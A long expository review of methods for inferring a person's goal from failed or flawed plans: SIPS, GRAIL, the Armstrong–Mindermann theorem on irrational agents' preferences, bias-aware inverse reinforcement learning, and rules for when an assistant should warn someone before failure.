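Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared SIPS with people in a small pilot. The paper reports eight participants, but its supplement reports five. The participants watched ten walks through mazes, six of which involved failure or a notable detour, and rated the possible goals every six steps. Ratings from SIPS correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. The Boltzmann model did worse even though the researchers gave it the actors' paths beforehand, which they had to do because its calculations for the mazes did not converge without them.

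SIPS and the Boltzmann model differ most when an actor turns back. In one maze, the actor first seemed to want the yellow gem, then went back for a second key. When she turned round, people's guesses switched to the blue gem. SIPS's inferences switched at the same point, and their correlation with people's guesses was 0.99 for this maze. The Boltzmann model favoured yellow for much longer, because it treats undoing a few steps as a fairly ordinary slip.

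They also measured accuracy in four kinds of task: carrying a passenger by taxi across a small grid, navigating the mazes, stacking lettered blocks to spell a word (a game called Block Words), and attacking computer servers. The actors were simulated bounded planners that often took poor routes. The table shows how often each method assigned the true goal the highest probability when given three-quarters of the actions.

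| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Boltzmann model | Boltzmann model given the paths beforehand | Plan recognition as planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 79% | 100% |
| Doors, Keys & Gems | 3 | 70% | 33% | 75% | 83% |
| Block Words | 5 | 97% | 53% | 93% | 100% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 80% | 5% | 100% | 100% |

Plan recognition as planning was the most accurate method in all four tasks, even though the actors planned with exactly the settings that SIPS assumed. But it was slow, taking about 330 seconds per step for the server attacks, compared with 27 for SIPS. The ordinary Boltzmann model also beat SIPS in the taxi task, which has only 125 states, few enough to calculate the value of every action. In the mazes and the server attacks, the Boltzmann model did no better than guessing.

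Early on, SIPS also often gives the true goal a higher probability than plan recognition as planning does. Halfway through the mazes, SIPS gave the true gem 51% on average, compared with 38% from plan recognition as planning. But by the three-quarter point, plan recognition as planning was ahead, with 64% against 54%.

These results provide little evidence about failed plans. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most of the tasks don't allow irreversible failure, so the actors usually took detours and still reached their goals. They also ran these tests without rejuvenation, which is hard to tune and slows SIPS down, though they say it is needed to infer goals from badly failed plans. The evidence that SIPS can infer goals from such plans comes from a few worked examples and the comparison with people.

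A helper rarely knows how an actor plans, so it matters how SIPS performs when it assumes the wrong planner. In the mazes, it ranked the true gem first 73% of the time when its assumptions were right. Accuracy fell to 53% for actors who gave up thinking much sooner than it assumed, and to 58% for actors who followed the Boltzmann formula. But it rose to 90% for actors who judged distance by the real paths through the maze, although SIPS assumed they ignored the walls. The goals of better planners are easier to infer, even when the observer is wrong about how they plan. When five people played, accuracy was 79% in the mazes and 73% in Block Words.

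Sometimes the behaviour itself makes the goal hard to infer. One set of simulated actors in Block Words had a very crude sense of how close they were to finishing, and moved almost at random. SIPS correctly inferred their word 43% of the time when it assumed the wrong planner and only 37% when it assumed the right one.

### Mistaken goals and mistaken actions

The bounded planner of 2020 never misremembers its goal and always does what it planned. Real actors sometimes misremember their goals or drop things, and Alanqary and colleagues added both kinds of mistake to the model. At each step, there is a small chance that the actor's goal gets scrambled, so that she tries to spell "paer" instead of "pear", and a similar chance that she later corrects it. There is also a small chance, 5% in the version that best matched people's judgements, that she does something other than what she planned.

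They then tested which of these mistakes people allow for when they infer a goal. In the first experiment, 18 people watched 16 walks through mazes, some flawless and others with a dead end, a detour or a corrected slip. In the second, 27 people watched an actor spell one of five known words in Block Words. She sometimes misspelled it, put a block on top of one she would need later, or picked up the wrong block.

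The full model correlated with people's judgements at 0.87 in the mazes and 0.86 in Block Words, higher than any other model tested. Alanqary and colleagues also tried versions with one kind of mistake removed. In the mazes, a model without planning mistakes did much worse on actors who had planned badly, and a model without action mistakes did much worse on actors who had slipped. This is better evidence than the overall correlation because it suggests that people distinguish planning mistakes from action mistakes.

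When an actor had stacked "paer", people were already sure that she meant "pear". The Boltzmann model does not allow for misspellings and rated "reap" as more likely, since it takes fewer moves to reach from there. In the mazes, the model came closest to people's judgements at the most random setting the researchers tried. In the small station, an actor at that setting would take each good step only about 1.3 times as often as each bad one, so the model can account for bad planning only by assuming that actors barely favour good steps.

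When actors in the mazes had taken only a few false steps, the Boltzmann model and the version without planning mistakes both matched people slightly better than the full model did. In Block Words, the Boltzmann model also did well on planning mistakes. Alanqary and colleagues suspect this is because those mistakes took only one or two actions to undo, so they looked like slips. Random error models small mistakes reasonably well, so the bounded planner is mainly useful for large ones.

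People could often infer the goal even when they couldn't say what had gone wrong. When asked afterwards, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the mazes and 70% of those in Block Words, but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. So a helper can know what an actor wants and still be wrong about why she is failing.

*Human Goal Recognition as Bayesian Inference* (Zhang, Kemp and Lipovetzky, 2024) reports a later and larger experiment that supports the general idea. It recruited 100 people to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes to marked squares. The participants first tried 23 puzzles themselves, nine of which had no solution. On average they took about 15 steps before declaring a puzzle impossible, so most had started moving before thinking it through.

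They then had to say which of two squares another player was aiming for. When only one of the squares was reachable, people slightly favoured it before the player had moved, at 56%. After the player took a single step towards the unreachable square, this fell to 24%, so people don't rule out a goal just because it is impossible. A model that assumed the player was planning as she went matched their judgements far better than plan recognition as planning did. But these players hadn't spoiled their own chances, since the puzzles were impossible from the start.

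### Learning how an actor goes wrong

SIPS needs someone to decide in advance how the actor plans and where her planning falls short. More recent work tries to learn this from behaviour. Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, infer both what each actor wants and how long she thinks. Their method predicted people's routes, remarks and chess moves at least as well as Boltzmann models did. The inferred thinking times were also longer for stronger chess players, which suggests they measure something real. In *More Than Irrational* (2025), a simulated assistant works out from an actor's movements how quickly she forgets. It learned to leave actors with good memories mostly alone and to remind moderately forgetful ones just before an important choice.

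*GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) does not assume a planner. In its example, a man can walk to the grocery either east and then north, or north and then east. The routes are equally long, but he always goes north first because that way leads through a park. If he sets off east today, he is probably going to work. A model based only on shortest routes can't distinguish the two trips, because going east is an equally good start for either.

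GRAIL learns such habits from earlier examples. For each possible goal, it trains a policy to imitate recorded actors who pursued that goal. The simplest version learns which action the actor took in each state. To infer a new actor's goal, GRAIL compares her actions with what each policy would have done and picks the goal whose policy comes closest. It is very fast because it never runs a planner.

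In a small grid with two goals, GRAIL identified the goal every time for actors who followed a habitual route, after seeing between 20% and 40% of their path. The comparison program, which had learned the best routes by trial and error, did about as well as chance. With six goals and actors who made pointless turns before each move, the simplest version of GRAIL had an F1 score of 0.84 (1 means every answer is right) after 30% of the path, and the comparison program had 0.57. When the actors took perfect routes, the comparison program scored higher, at 0.87 to GRAIL's 0.79. It also scored slightly higher with two goals and a tenth of the path visible, even when the actors made pointless turns.

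All of these oddities were simulated and fairly mild. The pointless turns didn't change the actor's path, and none of the tests included a dead end. So GRAIL can learn an actor's habits, but these tests don't show that it can recognise her goal once she has made it unreachable. It might if its recordings included failed attempts, but someone would have to label each attempt with what the actor had wanted, because behaviour alone isn't enough to separate what an actor wants from how she plans.

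A learned model can also make inference worse. In *Neurosymbolic Active Goal Recognition in Partially Observable Environments* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), an observer follows actors with different habits around a grid and infers both the goal and the type of actor. The researchers replaced a simple rule for predicting the actor's next step with a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, that they had trained on recorded walks. The observer then did worse in all nine combinations of grid size and starting distance. When it used the model only for confident predictions and the simple rule otherwise, it did about as well as with the rule alone.

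### The list of goals, the world and the map

SIPS and GRAIL both choose from a short list of goals that someone has written in advance. The probabilities on the list add up to 100%, so if the actor wants something else, the helper will still believe that she has one of the listed goals. If the woman with the suitcase is hurrying to platform 4 to meet her brother, a helper who has considered only "airport" and "home" will never think of this, however carefully he watches her.

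In Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, the list of possible goals is much longer. A hundred people watched an actor stack blocks and guessed which English word she was spelling. Each set of blocks allowed between 145 and 807 words of three to eight letters. The researchers adapted SIPS to generate words as it goes, much as a phone completes a half-typed word, and then to drop those that would make the actor's moves irrational. If she puts *i* on top of *nk*, "pink" becomes a candidate. If she then puts *t* on top of the *p* she would need next, "pink" becomes unlikely.

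This version matched people best when it kept only two guesses at a time. Its guesses then overlapped with theirs by 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.31 when it weighed every possible word. That difference is small, but keeping two guesses took far less computation. Two halves of the human group overlapped by 0.44. The version's goals still had to be words in a dictionary. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) instead writes goals as short computer programs, so that a robot can infer rules about order and arrangement that nobody has listed.

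The worlds in these experiments are also simple. SIPS's tasks have a limited set of actions, and each action always has the same result. A person has to write down the rules of each world before inference can start. *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to do this instead. The model reads a description of the puzzle and a series of pictures, then writes a formal version of the rules and of the actor. An extended version of SIPS then infers the actor's goal.

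They tested it on mazes with changed rules. In some, a door needed two keys, a key worked on every door of its colour, or a key opened only doors of a different colour. The same walk can then point to a different gem, because an agent that uses a reusable key still has it afterwards. Its answers were closer to people's than those of o3, a leading AI model at the time, which looked at the same mazes and answered directly. The answers got worse when the researchers kept the formal rules but had the vision-language model guess the probabilities, so the calculation itself helped. But the worlds were small grids, and the vision-language model had to read them one square at a time because it couldn't reliably read a whole scene at once.

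Finally, SIPS and the model of Alanqary and colleagues assume that the actor and the helper share a correct map. The actor who spends her key too early can see the second door but hasn't thought about it. The woman at the station may have planned carefully but wrongly believe that the airport train leaves from platform 4. A model that doesn't include false beliefs can explain her behaviour only as poor planning, a slip, or a sign that she isn't going to the airport.

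Some experiments have begun to separate beliefs from planning by hiding the keys in boxes. In *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024), observers judge both which gem a player wants and what she thought was in each box. The player still knows that the maze has a solution and that there are just enough keys. Many of the 18 scenarios in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025) involve a player who is wrong about the boxes, opens an empty one and has to make a new plan. She discovers her mistake when she opens the box, whereas the woman on platform 4 may not discover hers until the local train has left with her on it.

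## When a failed plan and a different goal look the same

A helper who allows for more kinds of mistake, whether in planning, action or belief, can recognise more failed plans, but more goals will also fit what he sees. If he allows for every kind, any behaviour fits any goal. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves this and argues that preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem.

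Their subject is *inverse reinforcement learning*, the usual name in machine learning for inferring what an agent wants from what it does. A *reward function* takes the place of the goal, giving every action in every state a number for how much the agent wants it. The goal "get inside" becomes a high number for actions that take her inside and a low one for the rest.

### A woman pushes a locked door

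A woman is pushing the door of a library. It is locked, but she keeps pushing. At least four accounts of her fit:

| What she wants | How she turns that into actions | What the helper should do |
|---|---|---|
| To get in | She tries to get what she wants, but thinks the door is only stuck. | Tell her it is locked, or unlock it |
| To make a noise | She chooses well, because the door rattles. | Leave her to it |
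| Nothing | She pushes doors out of habit, whatever she wants. | Nothing, since she has no goal to help with |
| To stay out | She always does what she thinks will serve her goal worst. | Keep the door locked |

Almost everyone would pick the first account. The helper can test the second by unlocking the door, just as he could loosen the lid for the man with the olives. If she goes straight in, she probably wasn't after the noise. But she would also go in if the last account were true, because she wants to stay out and does the worst thing she could for that goal. The third account also fits if she walks through open doors out of the same habit. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is about accounts like these two, which no test of her behaviour can rule out.

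### From behaviour to reward

The first premise is that a planner produces behaviour from a reward function. If π is the woman's policy, p her planner and R her reward function, then π = p(R). Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows her whole policy, meaning what she would do at every door, locked or not. Watching her for longer would therefore teach him nothing, but he still has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

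The helper can split the agent's behaviour into a planner and a reward function in too many ways. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. To prove this, choose the planner that produces the policy whatever the reward function is. The agent's behaviour alone therefore rules out no goal. Acting cautiously doesn't solve the problem either, because an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues shows that, whatever the helper does, there is some reward function for which the loss is at least half the largest loss possible.

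Scientists often have many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure how complex something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. A program that produces a planner and a reward function needs only one more instruction, to apply the first to the second, and it will produce the policy. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But three pairs, which they call *degenerate*, are hardly more complex than the policy:

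- She wants nothing. Every reward is 0, and her planner produces her policy regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does. An action has a reward of 1 if her policy picks it and 0 if not, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- She wants to avoid exactly what she does. An action has a reward of −1 if her policy picks it and 0 if not, and her planner picks the action with the lowest.

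None of the three accounts can help us recognise failure, because she has no goal to fail at on the first, never fails on the second, and always fails on the third.

The woman who wants to stay out is an example of a general trick. For any planner p, we can define −p as the planner that does with a reward function R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p(−R) = p(R), so an actor with the opposite planner and the opposite reward function behaves exactly the same. The program for the reversed pair is the program for the sensible pair with two minus signs added, so choosing the simpler explanation hardly helps us distinguish a woman who wants to get in from one who wants to stay out.

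The last premise, which Armstrong and Mindermann offer as a conjecture, is that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. A sensible account of a person has to describe her biases in great detail. In one experiment, for example, people's offers for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and more so for chocolate than for wine. People from different cultures also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and people change their own minds about it. Nobody has found a simple procedure for inferring preferences from behaviour, though many have tried.

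### Where the argument is weakest

These reasons show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the policy. Perhaps the shortest program that behaves like a particular woman works by specifying her goals, beliefs and typical errors. If so, the degenerate pairs would be slightly longer than the sensible pair, because they have to contain her policy, and a preference for simplicity would lead us to the sensible one.

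That still wouldn't rule out the reversed pair. If each extra bit of program halves an account's probability, and the two minus signs add three bits, then the reversed pair is one-eighth as probable as the sensible one. Most people are far more confident than that about what the woman wants.

The argument doesn't make science impossible, even though any set of observations fits endless theories. Armstrong explains why in his essay *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*. Suppose that invisible angels push every particle around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from Einstein's, but anyone who uses it will make the same predictions, so the difference doesn't matter. A difference between goals does matter, because a helper acts on the goal he infers. A comment on the essay describes someone who drinks coffee every day and never takes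 heroin. She may prefer not to drink coffee but be unable to wake up without it. Or she may be making a mistake by not trying heroin, because she would want it if she did. Both accounts can fit everything she does, but a helper who believed the first would cut down her coffee, and one who believed the second would bring her heroin.

The first premise, that people approximately maximise a reward function, is also open to question. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges it on the grounds that people have limited mental resources, hold values they can't measure on one scale, and construct their preferences as they go. This is a serious objection to summing up a person's whole life in a reward function, but it matters less when the question is whether she wants to go through a door. Dropping the premise wouldn't make the inference easier, because the helper would have even more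 kinds of explanation to choose from.

The problem comes from assuming that the woman could have any planner, including ones no human has ever had. To do better, the helper has to rule some planners out.

### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call an assumption *normative* if it is about the actor's reward function or planner and the helper can't derive it from observations. An example is the assumption that people mostly try to get what they want.

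Suppose the helper thinks there is a 95% chance that the woman always chooses what serves her goal best and a 5% chance that she always chooses what serves it worst. At first, he considers it equally likely that she wants to be in or out. When she pushes the door, he becomes 95% confident that she wants to get in. After a hundred pushes he is still 95% confident, because she would push every time whether she wanted to get in and chose well or wanted to be out and chose badly. His confidence about her goal comes entirely from his assumption about how she chooses.

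Armstrong argues in *normative assumptions need not be complex* that such an assumption can be simple and still be enough to pick out a very complex reward function. So the theorem doesn't mean that a machine needs a complete theory of human error before it can help anyone.

People seem to rely on shared assumptions. In *humans interpreting humans*, Armstrong observes that nearly everyone would think a man who turns red, shouts and throws a punch is angry, and would expect a drunk man to be worse at carrying out long-term plans. He suggests that people's judgments agree because they judge others in much the same way as they judge themselves. He turns this into an explicit normative assumption that one person's model of another's preferences and rationality is informative about them. This would explain how an eighteen-month-old can open the cabinet for the man with the magazines. The theorem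 still applies to her, but her assumptions about him are roughly right. They might not be right for a machine, or even for someone from a very different culture.

How a machine would get these assumptions is less clear. A critic in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects that it can't learn them just by watching people judge one another. The procedure people use to infer preferences is as hard to identify from behaviour as the preferences themselves, so someone has to supply at least part of it.

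### What else the helper could go on

The woman might say, "I need to get in." If people usually mean what they say, this is nearly conclusive evidence that she wants to get in. But speaking is also behaviour, and a woman who wanted to stay out but always chose the action that served her goals worst would say the same thing, because it might bring someone with a key. In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers speech as evidence, including expressions of regret such as "I shouldn't have done that!" People sometimes lie or deceive themselves, and any list of which statements are lies would also consist of statements by people. So the helper has to assume that some statements are reliable. Likewise, a frown is a sign of failure only if people frown when things go badly.

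The essay also shows how much these judgements depend on what we think people care about. Someone offers more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number. Someone else offers more because the seller complimented her instead of insulting her. A third person does the same, but knows the exchange will be broadcast. The behaviour is the same, yet Armstrong would call the first case a bias, the last perfectly rational, and the second something in between. Her reputation seems like something a person could care about, but a random number doesn't.

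Behaviour in easier tasks is often the best evidence a helper can get. If the woman goes into the library whenever the door is open, she probably wants to get in now. This assumes that she makes fewer mistakes with open doors than with locked ones, and that she wants the same thing today as on other days. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they are also normative.

A stronger version uses tasks in which the helper already knows what the actor wants. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) trained a model to infer the reward function directly from behaviour, using examples that paired behaviour with the true reward function. They didn't tell it how the actors planned. In simulated robot tasks, it inferred the goals behind even very bad demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. This gets round the theorem because the information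 about goals doesn't come from behaviour. But, as with GRAIL, someone has to supply the true goals, and new actors have to go wrong in the same ways as those in the training examples. People also learn from their mistakes, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that several earlier methods for learning how people fall short assume that their policy stays fixed over time.

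The helper may also know something about the woman's beliefs that he didn't infer from her actions. Suppose he saw the caretaker lock the library while she was out at lunch. He then has good reason to think she doesn't know it is locked. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of evidence, because it is about what can be inferred from behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very good hand, but Bob's confident play suggests he may have the one hand that beats it. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. In this hand, the two goals are opposites but lead to the same action.

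If Alice were a computer program, the observer could read her code. One version would calculate her chances from the cards and the other from Bob's behaviour. So evidence about what goes on inside an actor can distinguish between goals that would produce the same actions. The observer still has to interpret that evidence correctly, since a variable named "cards" might not represent the cards. The man at the library similarly assumes that people don't know about things they had no way of noticing, but that is much safer than most of the other assumptions.

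### When the actor knows more than the helper

A helper can also see a mistake where there isn't one, because the actor knows something the helper doesn't. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with doctors who always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. A quarter of the patients have low blood pressure, but the records don't include blood pressure. Someone using the usual methods would conclude that B is the better treatment and that a quarter of the decisions were mistakes.

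The records fit this conclusion and the truth equally well. An observer who trusts the records will blame the doctors, even though the records may be incomplete. Benac and colleagues instead trust the doctors and calculate the least missing information that would make every decision look sensible. When they hid more information in their tests, this estimate rose in proportion. The method can't recover the missing information, but it can indicate that some may be missing.

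The man at the library may be in the same position. If the woman has a friend inside who will open up when he hears the rattling, pushing a locked door is a good plan. The helper can't always work out her beliefs by watching her. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) shows that an agent's beliefs about the world can also only partly be determined from its behaviour.

### What a known bias reveals

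In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) measured how much it matters whether the helper's model of the actor is right. They simulated the actors because with real people they would first have had to find out what each person truly wanted, which is the problem they were studying.

The actors had eight kinds of flaw. Some chose noisily, as in the Boltzmann formula. Others were too optimistic or pessimistic, misjudged how much control they had over events, felt losses more strongly than gains, cared mainly about the best moment of an experience, or were short-sighted in one of three ways. In 20 small random worlds, an observer who knew exactly how an actor was flawed had to infer which of 64 reward functions the actor had.

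After 30 steps, seven of the eight flaws, at the right strength, made the actor's goal easier to infer than a perfectly rational actor's. The exception was feeling losses more than gains.

Different goals can lead to the same rational behaviour, so an agent's mistakes can reveal goals that rational behaviour would hide. In one grid, a large reward lay on the far side of a hole and a smaller one lay closer. The rational actor always went round the hole to the large reward, so the observer never learned whether she cared about the small one. A short-sighted actor went for the small reward if she valued it. Random slips can also help. A woman who always picks apples over pears shows only that she prefers apples, but if she sometimes takes a pear by mistake, the frequency of her mistakes indicates how strong the preference is.

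They found the same effect in a driving simulation, where the observer had to infer which of four sets of priorities a driver had. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead always merged into the gap between two cars. Those who planned only three or five steps ahead merged too, unless they cared a lot about speed, in which case they left the road to overtake. The observer's probability for the true priorities averaged about 50% for drivers who planned three steps ahead, 44% for five steps and 25% for seven, which is no better than a guess. (These are geometric means, which I have worked out from the scores in the paper.)

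A helper who gets the flaw wrong is much worse off. When Chan and colleagues had the observer treat biased actors as merely noisy, its conclusions were often worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In the grid, a short-sighted actor who heads for a nearby reward may not have considered the larger one further away. An observer who thinks she is noisy will conclude that she values the nearby reward almost as much as the larger one, and will become more confident in this false conclusion as it sees more of the same behaviour.

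A rough model was often good enough. In many cases the observer did better by assuming the right kind of flaw at the wrong strength than by assuming noise. Even assuming the wrong form of short-sightedness worked better than assuming noise. Most of these worlds were tiny, and real people have many flaws at once, so the size of the benefit may not carry over. But the result shows that the more accurate a helper's model of how the actor errs, the more a failed attempt reveals about her goal.

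### How wrong the model can be

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derived how much error the standard models tolerate. A helper who assumes that the actor is perfectly rational has no margin for error, while one who uses the Boltzmann formula has some. If he only needs to know which behaviour would be best for her, her errors can follow almost any pattern, as long as she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often. If he also needs to rank all the worse alternatives correctly, he can be wrong only about β, the number for how reliable she is.

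Many failed plans break the first of these conditions, because the action the actor takes most often is not the best one. The woman at the library keeps pushing the front door when she should look for the side entrance. The Boltzmann formula is therefore safest to use when the actor mostly does the right thing, which is also when she least needs help.

Errors about the actor's beliefs or patience have worse results. If the helper is slightly wrong about what she thinks her actions will lead to, or about how much less she cares about later rewards, he may infer a reward function that is almost unrelated to hers. Suppose a lever seems to give a prize half the time and a fine the other half, and the actor doesn't care whether she pulls it. The helper can infer that the prize and the fine cancel out, but not whether each is worth one point or a million. If he assumes a million and the odds are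 really 51 to 49 in favour of the prize, he will value each pull at 20,000 points when it may be worth almost nothing to her.

This is a worst case, and a helper who considers only modest stakes would not make that particular mistake. Skalse and Abate also prove that arbitrarily small changes in the observed behaviour can cause large errors, but note that their proof depends on actors who hardly care about anything. So their results show that a nearly correct model can give a badly wrong answer, but not how often this happens.

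*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes stronger assumptions and reaches a milder conclusion. If a reward function close to the actor's true one explains her behaviour in every environment, then what the observer learns will work about as well in new environments as her own behaviour does. This result covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or whose behaviour is somewhat noisier than the observer thinks. It may not cover someone who plans too few steps ahead, because her behaviour might not fit any single reward function close to her own.

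### Testing instead of watching

If two accounts predict the same behaviour but call for different help, a helper who only watches will be wrong at least half the time under one of them. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves this for records of any length. It also lists what could settle which account is right: a reliable statement of what the person wants, a good reason to exclude one account, or an intervention.

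*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines what an intervention can achieve, using a model in which a user repeatedly chooses between options and learns from experience how often each one succeeds, but may misperceive the results. An observer sees only her choices. Suppose she notices only half of her successes. She will then think an option that succeeds 80% of the time succeeds 40% of the time, and will choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the true rate were 40%. The observer can only guess which of these two users she is, however long he watches.

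Biechy and colleagues then consider confirmation bias, where the more the user already believes in an option, the more likely she is to overlook its failures. The observer can test for this by making her preferred option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user will give up on it, but a biased user who started out confident enough will probably choose it again. They calculate how many failures the observer needs to reach any desired level of certainty.

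The same test is useless for the user who misses half of her successes. She notices every failure, just as an unbiased user does, so a run of failures affects both in the same way. A helper therefore needs some idea of how an actor might be going wrong before he can choose a test that would reveal it. Another drawback of this test is that he has to make her fail to find out how she errs.

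## Estimating the chance of failure while there is still time

A helper who doesn't want to make the actor fail has to judge from the start of the actor's attempt how it will end. Knowing what the actor wants isn't enough, and sometimes it isn't necessary.

Suppose the woman with the suitcase has told the man on the bench that she is flying to Rome, and is now running down to an underpass that leads to every platform. He is sure of her goal, but can't tell whether she will come up at platform 4 or platform 9. Now suppose she has said nothing, and is running to catch a train on platform 4 that the driver is about to take to the depot. She might want to go to the airport, the city centre or her village, but that train won't take her to any of them. The man can be sure that she is failing, and can help by telling her the train is out of service, without knowing where she is going.

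### Adding up the ways to fail

The *failure probability*, P_F, is the helper's probability that the actor, left alone, won't reach her goal:

P_F = the sum over all goals and plans of P(goal, plan | observations) × P(failure | goal, plan)

The actor will follow a plan that looks good to her, so the plan's probability depends on what she believes, but whether it fails depends on how things really are. Suppose the man thinks there is a 70% chance that the woman wants to go to the airport and a 30% chance that she wants to go home. If she wants the airport, he thinks there is an 80% chance that she will board the local train without checking the board. If she wants to go home, the local train is the right one. P_F is therefore 0.7 × 0.8, or 56%.

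A helper who uses SIPS, the method that tracks many guesses about the actor's goal and plan, can estimate P_F, the chance that she fails, from those guesses. In the maze with two locked doors, the actor wanted the locked gem and used her key too early in 30 of his 200 guesses, so P_F was 15% before she moved. P_F was 94% once she had unlocked the first door, but by then a warning was useless. To prevent a failure like this, he has to warn her while he still thinks she may well succeed.

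### An oil spill in the kitchen

*HELP! Providing Proactive Support in the Presence of Knowledge Asymmetry* (Caglar and Sreedharan, 2024) works out when a helper should speak if the actor is wrong about the task. A *knowledge asymmetry* is a difference between what the actor believes about the task and what the helper knows.

Their example is a kitchen with a wall down the middle and an oven in each half. The actor starts in the left half and wants to switch on one of the ovens. A door in the wall lets people through from left to right but not back. Since her last visit, someone has spilled oil in front of the right-hand oven, and she could hurt herself if she stepped in it. The helper is a program that has detected the oil through sensors around the room. It has no body, so it can only give her information.

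The helper knows her goal, which either oven would meet, but not which oven she will walk to. It keeps two models of the task, one as she believes it to be and one as it really is. Each model lists the facts, such as which squares are clear, and what each action requires and changes. Here the models differ only in the facts about the oil, but they could also differ in the rules, for example if she didn't know the door was one-way. P_F is the probability that she is following a plan that works in her model but fails in the true one.

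Walking to the right-hand oven is a good plan for someone who doesn't know about the oil. The helper can therefore use standard methods of goal inference, which assume a competent actor, and still predict that she will fail. This approach doesn't cover an actor who knows all the facts but plans badly. The helper also needs to know what she believes, and may not be able to tell from her behaviour alone.

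### Turning failure into a goal

Even a simple task can have far too many plans to check one by one. Caglar and Sreedharan therefore combine the two models into a single planning problem. Every fact appears in it twice, once as the actor believes it and once as it is. They also add a flag that starts out false.

The helper then considers plans made of actions possible in the actor's model. If an action is also possible in reality, both copies of the facts change. If it isn't, for instance because it would take her onto the oil, the flag goes up and stays up. Every plan she might follow ends with an oven on, at least in her mind, and with the flag either up or down.

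The question of whether the actor's plan will fail is now a choice between two goals, "oven on, flag up" and "oven on, flag down". The actor doesn't know the flag exists, but the helper can still treat these like any other pair of goals and use Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method, which needs only a few searches, however many plans there are.

The estimate of P_F is rough because the method doesn't count plans. Even if nine out of ten equally short routes to an oven crossed the oil, the best unsafe route would look no more likely than the best safe one.

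### Why confidence comes too late

On Caglar and Sreedharan's grid, the actor can move diagonally and starts six steps from each oven. If she walks two squares straight ahead, she is four steps from each, so the helper has learned nothing about which one she wants. Her third step takes her either into the doorway or past it.

She first shows which oven she wants by going through the door, which also traps her on the wrong side of the wall. If the helper tells her about the oil only then, she won't slip, but she can't switch on either oven. It should have told her when she reached the door, even though she might still have been going to the left-hand oven.

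### The early-warning rule

Ideally, the helper would consider every way the attempt could continue and every later moment when it could speak. The standard model for such decisions is a *partially observable Markov decision process*, in which the helper must act without knowing an important fact, here the actor's plan. Solving one exactly is usually too slow, so Caglar and Sreedharan propose a rule that looks only one step ahead.

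Speaking has a cost, because it distracts the actor and she may start to ignore a helper that warns her needlessly. Staying silent costs nothing if her plan will work. If it won't, there is a probability q that her very next step is fatal, meaning that she can no longer reach her goal after it. If the step isn't fatal, the rule assumes that the helper will speak straight afterwards. So the helper should speak now if

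P_F × [q × cost of failure + (1 − q) × cost of speaking] > cost of speaking

Suppose P_F and q are both 0.3, and the loss is 1 from speaking and 10 from failure. The expected loss from silence is 0.3 × (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 1) = 1.11, which is more than 1, so the helper speaks, even though the actor would probably have been fine. If q were 0.2, the expected loss from silence would be 0.84 and the helper would wait. If the next step couldn't be fatal, the helper would wait however sure it was that the actor was failing, because a warning would work just as well one step later.

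A helper who follows Caglar and Sreedharan's rule can speak later than the ideal policy would, although they argue that the rule is cautious and that this never happens. Waiting can bring a penalty even when the actor's plan is fine, because the helper may still be unsure after the actor's next step and have to speak anyway. For example, suppose that P_F is 0.3, q is 0.2, and the actor's next few steps will reveal nothing about her plan unless one of them is fatal. Her next step has a 6% chance of being fatal. Waiting for it and then speaking therefore has an average penalty of 0.06 × 10 + 0.94 × 1 = 1.54, and waiting longer has an even higher one. Speaking now has a penalty of only 1, but under the rule the helper waits. The rule works better in the kitchen, where one more step shows which oven she wants.

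### Testing the rule

Caglar and Sreedharan tested two helpers on four standard planning puzzles. One helper waited until failure was more likely than success, and the other used the early-warning rule. A planning program played the actor. To give the actor false beliefs, they took each puzzle's true rules and randomly deleted five of the things that actions require or undo, so that she would try things that couldn't work. They made five altered sets of rules for each puzzle and paired each set with five problems, which gave 25 combinations per puzzle.

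The table shows the averages when the helpers used a planner that finds the best plans:

| Puzzle | Step at which the actor fails | Waiting for confidence: warnings that came too late | Early-warning rule: warnings that came too late | Early-warning rule: step at which the helper speaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elevator (carrying passengers between floors) | 4.0 | 3.6 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1.0 |
| Rovers (exploring a planet) | 7.0 | 4.8 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.9 |
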